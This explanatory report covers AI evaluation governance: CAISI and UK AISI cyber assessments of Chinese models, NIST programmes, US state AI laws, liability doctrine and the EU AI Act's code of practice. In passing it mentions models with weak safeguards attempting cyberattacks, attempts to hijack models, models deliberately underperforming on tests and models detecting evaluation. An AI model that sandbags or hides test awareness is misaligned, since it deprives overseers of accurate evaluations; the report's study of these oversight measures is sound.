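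The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, so users could download the model for a month before they could read the results. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

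CAISI makes these comparisons by combining results from many tasks into a single score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The higher-scoring model has odds of 10 to 1 and would solve the same task about 91% of the time.

In the assessment, GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it or persuade it to break its rules.

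Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 16 July. CAISI and UK AISI tested it and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to make the weights public. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a small set of cyber tests.

One test was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target's machine. The strongest American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

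Another test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

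The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the public versions keep these safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. A weaker model that cooperates could be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack than a stronger one that refuses.

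Such reports have less direct influence on developers than tests under an agreement, because CAISI has no working relationship with them and nobody can recall published weights. Their main readers are officials and potential customers. Republican senator Budd (2026) praised CAISI's earlier work on DeepSeek for helping researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

That purpose also gives readers a reason for caution. CAISI's official tasks include assessing foreign competition and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, so it has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. Its reports still include findings that favour the Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's relative resistance to hijacking. UK AISI, which has a different mandate, shared responsibility for the results on Kimi K3.

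### NIST's blind-data programme

In July 2026 NIST launched another voluntary programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), to deal with contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. Volunteers have their models tested on unseen ("blind") data in an isolated environment that NIST controls. NIST provides everyone with the same data, measures and scoring, which makes the results easier to compare (NIST, 2026).

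NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, while CAISI handles the testing agreements with frontier developers. AITE also has a different aim, since it begins with image analysis rather than dangerous capabilities. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks test how well models that handle both images and text can analyse pictures in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more tasks over time.

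Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) notes that NIST does not intend the test data for training models. If the data stay secret, a high score is better evidence of ability than a similar score on a public benchmark. But secret tasks may still measure the wrong thing, and outsiders are less likely to spot errors in questions they cannot see. Because participation is voluntary, developers that expect to do badly may also choose not to take part.

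### Limits on what CAISI publishes

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman did not address the instruction directly and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

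According to the *Journal*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. He already had a role in running the centre. In October Reuters relayed a report that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it.

The pause came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It makes sense to keep some findings secret for a time, because attackers could learn from a detailed report which model would help them most, or find a weakness before the developer has fixed it. Budd supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, but in late June he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers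 and companies that build tests.

CAISI soon resumed publishing, with its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint work on Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST's list of the centre's news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. ABC News's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad.

The assessments published since June all focus on Chinese models. This pattern began before the reported pause. The most recent item on NIST's list about a pre-release test of an American model dates from late 2024, although the list is incomplete. The June instruction may have reinforced a practice CAISI had already adopted.

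Even the reports on Chinese models now seem to cover less. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, and Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary about this in August. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for that research. Khanna also asked why the centre had lost two leaders within months. One had left after four days, and the other had resigned in July.

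UK AISI, by contrast, publishes results for named American models. On its hardest set of cyber tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. By the time of the Kimi K3 report, the best American models completed it in six or seven of ten. The public can follow a growing risk through figures like these without learning how to carry out an attack.

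Without similar reports from CAISI, nobody outside government and the companies can tell how often its tests find serious problems or how often developers fix them. A company that ignored a warning would look the same as one whose model passed every test. Readers also see the weaknesses of Chinese models in more detail than those of American ones, which could make American models seem safer than they are.

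Developers' own announcements only partly fill the gap, since companies are more likely to publicise a flaw they repaired quickly than one they chose to leave in place. But the announcements show that secrecy can be temporary. OpenAI described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after fixing them, and CAISI could likewise publish its own findings once the flaws are fixed.

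## How can a voluntary guideline gain legal force?

A voluntary guideline gains legal force when something already binding refers to it or relies on it. A legislature can name it in a statute, a government buyer can write it into a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The United States has examples of each, and the EU's AI Act gives a role to a voluntary code.

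### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The first is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act does not require developers to follow any NIST guideline.

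That duty requires a company only to describe how it approaches incorporating such standards, although the Office of the Governor of California (2025) summarised it as describing how a company "has incorporated" them. A developer that rejected a NIST practice could apparently explain its decision and still comply. The Act does not define "national standards", so it is unclear whether a NIST draft would count. But a company that writes in its framework that it follows a NIST practice must follow it.

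The Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training that the developer adds to an earlier model. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework. They must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act's penalty clause names only large developers.

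"Catastrophic risk" means the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Guidance on testing for housing discrimination therefore falls outside the framework requirement.

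A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new frontier model. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads people about whether it complies. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so damage to its reputation may hurt it more than the fine.

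SB 53 gives federal guidance a more direct role in incident reporting. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

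A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office. Meeting the federal standards then counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet them violates the Act. Federal advice that has no penalty of its own would then carry one, but only for developers that opted in, and they could later opt out. CAISI's recent practices for handling incidents could qualify only if they contained reporting standards of this kind.

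Federal arrangements can also weaken the Act, which does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a CAISI testing agreement counts as a contract and requires results to be kept secret, a developer might argue that the Act does not require it to publish them. No one outside the government and the companies knows the agreements' terms well enough to say how often this could happen.

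The California Legislature said it had stopped relying on voluntary action because not all major developers reported consistently or in enough detail, even though they had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. New York's legislature made almost the same finding in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments that she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but differ in other ways:

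| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe about standards | How the developer "approaches" incorporating them | "In detail", how the developer "handles" incorporating them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
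| Can federal guidance replace the state's reporting rules? | Yes, if the state designates it | Yes, if the state designates it, but the developer must copy its federal reports to the state |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay a share of its costs. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office can issue rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Without new legislation, it might therefore ask developers for more information about how they use standards.

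### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Other statutes give companies that follow a guideline a defence if the state sues. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It mainly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as developing an AI system to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and companies first get 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that a company could have fixed to $200,000 for one that it could not, with daily penalties if a violation continues.

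Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company is not liable if it discovers its violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework

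NIST's 2024 profile applies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. The provision is awkwardly worded, but following the profile does not seem to be enough, because the company must also have discovered the violation. A company that discovered the violation through red teaming would not need to have followed the profile.

The defence probably has limited value, because companies seldom need an internal review to discover what they intended. It may matter most when employees did something their managers had not approved. The statute refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so if NIST rewrites the document, the conditions for the defence change without a vote in Texas. The White House has already directed NIST to revise the wider framework, so political influence over NIST's guidance could affect cases in state courts.

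Colorado's 2024 AI Act linked its defence more closely to NIST. The Act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make or influence important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. To use the defence under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured its violation through user feedback, red teaming or an internal review. It also had to prove that it complied with both NIST's risk framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The defence applied only when the attorney general sued, so it gave no protection against a lawsuit by someone the system had harmed.

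No court appears to have tested the defence. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It supersedes the entire original framework, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A legal challenge by xAI was still pending when Polis signed the replacement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that the challenge could delay the new law.

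The new law contains no NIST defence. It also drops the requirements to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, conduct annual impact assessments and maintain a risk-management programme, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision, explain unfavourable outcomes and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), complying with these rules is not a defence to claims under other laws, including discrimination and product liability laws.

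Colorado's change of course shows that a safe harbour is useful only if the law also imposes a duty that companies fear breaching. Once Colorado removed most of the duties, companies had little left to defend against and less legal reason to follow NIST's framework.

### Government purchasing

A government can make a guideline binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. For example, NIST's Special Publication 800-171 describes how organisations should protect sensitive federal information on their own computers. The guideline itself carries no penalty, but the Defense Department's contracts require many suppliers to follow it and report a score for how fully they do so.

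In 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110 for how well it followed a NIST guideline. A consultant told the company the following year that its true score was −142. In 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who knowingly make false claims for payment. No court ruled on the allegations, but the case shows that a false report about following such a guideline can be expensive.

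Federal purchasing of AI has not gone that far. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, directs agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as AI that will influence decisions about people's rights or safety, before using it. The memorandum binds the agencies, and it affects a company when an agency asks for test results or declines to buy without them.

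CAISI is helping to develop the tests under a memorandum it signed with the General Services Administration (GSA) in March 2026. The GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessing systems before deployment and for tools to measure their performance afterwards. CAISI will also choose benchmarks, interpret the results and carry out hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. The memorandum places no duties on companies, but agencies could make CAISI's methods a condition of sale by writing them into contracts.

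Suppliers can resist government attempts to write standard contract terms for AI. On 6 March 2026, the GSA published a draft clause that contracting officers would have to include whenever they bought AI capabilities (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). After industry asked for more time, the agency extended the comment deadline and left the clause out of its next contract update (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026).

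A revised draft on 17 June covered only the safeguarding of data in large language models, which is different from evaluating what a model can do. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft would still impose "substantial obligations" on contractors that process government data with large language models.

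States can use their purchasing power too. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, of 30 March 2026, directed two California departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Companies might have to attest to and explain their safeguards in several areas, including preventing the distribution of illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026). The recommendations were due on 28 July.

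Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that suppliers will have to meet California's standard or lose a market they cannot afford to leave, with "no legislation needed". That may prove right, but the order itself required only recommendations, and Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest". Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) points out that the order also does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts.

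Purchasing is also limited as a way to enforce guidelines because a developer can refuse to sell to the government. Large American developers have strong reasons to want government customers, but a foreign developer that gives away its model weights may have none.

### Guidelines as evidence of negligence

A person harmed by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence without relying on any AI statute. In most American states, the person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. A voluntary guideline can help show what reasonable care required.

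Courts have long accepted this kind of evidence in other fields. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a nine-year-old girl broke her leg on a school climbing frame in South Carolina. Her family wanted the jury to hear about playground safety guidelines from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, and about an industry standard. The trial judge excluded both because the school district had never adopted them, and the jury found for the district. The state's Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the jury should have heard the evidence. It did not hold that ignoring the guidelines was automatically negligent, a stronger rule that courts usually reserve for breaches of statutes and regulations.

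Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios, but a federal appeals court still found the owners at fault because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow every NIST practice and still lose if a jury decided reasonable care required more.

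It is still uncertain how these rules will apply to AI evaluation. No court appears to have used a NIST guideline on AI testing in a reported decision to judge whether a model's developer took reasonable care. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect developers to face more liability if they neglect leading safety practices such as rigorous red teaming. They also warn of substantial uncertainty about how courts will apply existing doctrine.

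In *AI Malpractice* (2024), law professor Bryan Choi links a guideline's legal force to the state of the science. Where experts agree on basic standards, he would have courts apply the ordinary test of reasonable care. Where they disagree, he favours the more forgiving test used for doctors, who can usually defend themselves by showing that they followed an accepted professional practice. For the near term, he argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. A guideline would then matter much less, because the court would not need to decide what counts as careful testing.

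If courts adopt Choi's distinction, they will give more weight to settled advice, such as setting aside separate questions for the final result, than to advice on newer problems, such as models detecting that they are being tested without revealing it. A draft would also be less persuasive than a final guideline.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act protects a developer from negligence claims in return for publishing a framework. A plaintiff could use the framework as evidence of precautions the company considered necessary.

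### Broken promises as deception

A company that publicly claims to follow a guideline but does not may be violating laws against deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such practices, and states have similar laws. In general, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was important enough to affect their decisions.

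The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary programmes. In 2014 it settled with 12 companies that still claimed to be certified under a US-EU data-protection arrangement after their certifications had lapsed. Joining was voluntary, but the agency objected that the companies had misled the public about their status.

The FTC has also acted on claims about AI testing. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the agency said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. In 2025 the company accepted an order not to make such claims without reliable evidence. Like the data-protection cases, this was a settlement, so it shows how the agency reads the law but sets no precedent for the courts.

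Courts have reached different results when companies were sued over public statements about their conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed over Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties settled before trial. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the company's published ethics code. The court regarded the code as aspirational, so investors could not treat it as a guarantee of good conduct. The case arose under securities law, but the same distinction between aspirations and guarantees could decide a dispute about AI. The statement "we test every model with at least ten attempts per task" is easier to prove false than "we are committed to responsible testing."

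Another ruling shows that published advice can matter even when a company never promised to follow it. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued over its security practices. Wyndham argued that it had no fair warning of what the law required. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2015, partly because the FTC had published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices at issue. A court might give less weight to advice from NIST, which, unlike the FTC, does not enforce the law.

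No court appears to have ruled that an AI developer acted deceptively by breaking a voluntary safety commitment to a government. One obstacle to such a ruling is vague wording, and another is the need to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Someone who buys a chatbot to write emails may not care how its developer tests whether it will help with biological weapons. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies whether or not the statements affect consumers' buying decisions.

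### Why companies follow advice that does not bind them

Companies often follow official advice without waiting for a court to decide whether they must. To examine why, Nicholas Parrillo of Yale Law School interviewed 135 people from federal agencies, industry and non-governmental organisations for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He asked people in fields such as drugs, banking and environmental protection how they treated guidance documents, which in principle leave both officials and companies free to take another approach. Because he did not choose people at random, his study is better at explaining how the pressure to follow guidance works than at measuring how common it is.

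Parrillo identified four main reasons for compliance. First, many companies need an agency's approval before they can act. A drug company that departs from official advice risks a long delay while reviewers consider its alternative, and the delay may cost more than following the advice. Second, companies under frequent inspection depend on a good relationship with the agency, so they avoid fights over small matters.

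Third, a company's own compliance staff often share the regulator's outlook, and they have more influence over colleagues when they can point to an official document. Finally, a company may fear enforcement. An investigation is expensive and can damage the company's reputation, even if it would probably win in court.

He also found that officials were often reluctant to approve exceptions. Each request takes time to consider, and granting one company an exception may prompt its competitors to demand the same treatment. In his view, the pressure on companies came mostly from how regulation was organised, and only rarely from officials trying to coerce them.

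Parrillo's findings apply only partly to AI evaluation, because the agencies he studied had legal power over the companies they advised and CAISI has no such power over AI developers. Developers don't need CAISI's approval, and it can't penalize them.

The other two reasons are more relevant. Developers that share unreleased models with CAISI want to protect that relationship, especially if they also want federal contracts. Their safety staff can cite a NIST document when they argue for more testing time. A developer with no government customers and a small safety team would feel much less pressure. If a future law required approval before release, the same guideline could become very hard to ignore.

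### An example: one ignored practice

Suppose NIST finalises its benchmark guideline and advises evaluators testing for misuse to give a model at least ten attempts at each task. A large American developer gives its new model one attempt at each hacking task. The model fails the hardest task, a simulated attack on a company network, and the developer releases it with weak safeguards. Criminals then use the model to run an agent that attacks a hospital with almost no human direction. Two patients suffer serious injuries, and the hospital loses $40 million.

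Under SB 53, the result depends first on what the developer wrote in its framework. If the developer promised to follow NIST's guideline and didn't, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, even if nobody was hurt. The money would go to the state, not the patients. If the framework described the company's own method, ignoring NIST's guideline would not in itself be a violation.

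The developer would also have published a summary of its tests. If the developer stated there that the model could not carry out serious cyberattacks, the attorney general might call that misleading. The developer could reply that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. NIST's guideline would then be relevant evidence of whether it was reasonable to rely on one attempt. The harm is well below the Act's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, so the developer probably would not have to report the attack as a critical safety incident. The analysis in New York would be much the same for conduct after 1 January 2027, except that the framework would have to explain the developer's approach to standards in detail.

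The developer would probably not need the Texas defence, because it did not intend to encourage crime and the Texas law separately protects developers when someone else uses their system in a prohibited way. Colorado's old defence would not have helped, because that Act concerned discrimination. Colorado's new law has no such defence.

If the developer sold the model to a federal agency, the agency's remedies would depend on the contract. If the contract required the developer to follow NIST's practice, the agency could claim breach of contract. If the developer had knowingly certified that it complied when it did not, it could also face a claim under the False Claims Act, as MORSECORP did. Without such a requirement, the agency could still choose a different supplier next time.

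The patients' best option would be to sue for negligence. They could offer the guideline as evidence that a careful developer would have made ten attempts, and the developer could try to show that its method was just as good. The hospital might have more trouble suing, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Causation could be the hardest part. Suppose the model succeeds at the simulated attack in 10% of independent attempts. A single attempt would miss the danger 90% of the time, while ten attempts would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of revealing it. This would help the patients, since claimants in civil cases usually have to show that something is more likely than not. If NIST had advised only five attempts, the probability would be 41%, and the developer could argue that following the advice would probably have changed nothing. The patients would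 also need to show that the developer would then have strengthened its safeguards, and that the criminals would not have used another model instead.

A deception claim would depend on what the company had told the public. If the company had stated on its website that it followed NIST's testing practices, the FTC or a state attorney general could start with that statement. If it had said nothing about NIST, they would have little basis for such a claim.

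A developer that makes specific promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises or none, so its lawyers have a reason to remove exact numbers and named guidelines from its public documents. SB 53 limits how much large developers can leave out by requiring them to address ten subjects, but it sets no minimum level of detail. New York's law requires detail, and from January the state's new office can make rules specifying how much.

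## How does the EU's voluntary code work alongside the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, whether or not they sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

### What the Act requires

The Act's duties fall on "providers", the companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market, including foreign ones. The AI Office generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must:

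- keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found, and give it to the AI Office on request
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the material it used for training

The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless those models pose "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk.

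A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four further duties. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and document its attempts to make the model misbehave.

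The Act does not name any benchmark, specify how many attempts a model should get at each task, or set a score that should prevent a release. A provider with only the Act to go on would have to guess what the AI Office would accept.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### How experts wrote the code

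Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups. They published three drafts before the final version, which appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and just over three weeks before the duties began.

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so it applies to a few companies. The *Code of Practice Explorer* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that three of the four working groups contributed to this chapter.

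### The evaluation steps in the Safety and Security chapter

A provider that signs this chapter makes ten commitments. It first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks, including when it will run quicker tests during development. It then carries out a full assessment before release.

The provider first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios describing how each harm could happen.

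Next, the provider gathers general evidence about each risk, for example from published research and past incidents, and evaluates the model. The chapter lists suitable methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and uplift studies. The provider can choose among them, but some testing must be open-ended so that evaluators can find unexpected abilities.

An appendix sets standards for this testing. Other evaluators should be able to reproduce the results, and the tests should resemble real use. Evaluators must try to bring out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. NIST's draft on benchmarks gives some similar advice, but nobody makes a commitment to a regulator to follow it.

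Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with "risk tiers" that it has defined in advance. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the current model has not reached. The provider must also allow a safety margin for error and for changes after the test.

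Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated network attack in 50% of attempts, and adds a margin of 15 percentage points to the measured success rate. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts stays below the 50% threshold, because 30 + 15 is 45. If a model succeeds in 40% of attempts, the provider must treat it as having reached the threshold.

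If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. This rule is more definite than anything in NIST's guidance, but the provider chooses the 50% and the 15 points. The code does not set a common limit, though the AI Office can question the provider's choices.

By the time it releases a model, the provider sends the AI Office a report describing the model, its tests and why it considers the risks acceptable. In some cases it can send an interim report and finish the full one up to 15 business days later. It does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

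After release, the provider monitors the model and gives some outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. It must also make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for some other serious harms.

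### What signing does, and does not do, in law

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act grant a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, and only for the duties that the standard covers. Signing the code does not give a company this presumption, although people commonly claim that it does. For example, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, regulators will treat a company that follows the code as having met its duties under the Act.

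The same articles give the code a weaker role. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers "may rely on" a code "to demonstrate compliance". A signatory can therefore offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission can still find that the company has broken the Act. Companies that use neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

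The practical benefits of signing come mainly from European Commission policy. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. It expects other providers to explain how their own methods meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures point by point. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can withdraw its signature at any time. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

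No harmonised standard covering the duties of general-purpose model providers appears to have been published by early December 2026, so providers cannot yet use the stronger protection. Standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, are also late. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, acknowledges that the delay made compliance harder than expected. It postpones the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, but leaves the duties for general-purpose models in force.

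A future standard could also make the code less important. The Act lets providers rely on the code only "until" a harmonised standard is published, and leaves unclear what would happen if the first standard covered only some of the duties.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. If they had not, the Commission could have set common rules through an implementing act, a form of binding EU legislation that must involve a committee of member states. The Commission must keep monitoring the code, so it could apparently still set such rules if it later found the code inadequate.

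Article 56 of the AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", but in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus replaced the relevant paragraph with a version that omits this power. The change is easy to miss because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* prints the old and new wording together.

The Act's rules on fines are the only ones that directly attach a consequence to commitments in the code. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order to fix a problem. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, but the article does not specify whether they should lower the fine. A company that had kept most of its commitments could argue for a reduction,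 and a broken commitment might help to show negligence.

### Two providers, one signature

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, each with a turnover of €2 billion. Each trains a model using 4 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell it in the EU. Alder has signed the whole code and Birch has refused.

Alder and Birch must both notify the Commission, evaluate their models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Alder follows the code's steps and sends the AI Office its framework and model report. Birch, which refused to sign the code, uses its own method and has to describe it and explain why it is good enough. The Commission suggests comparing that method with the code.

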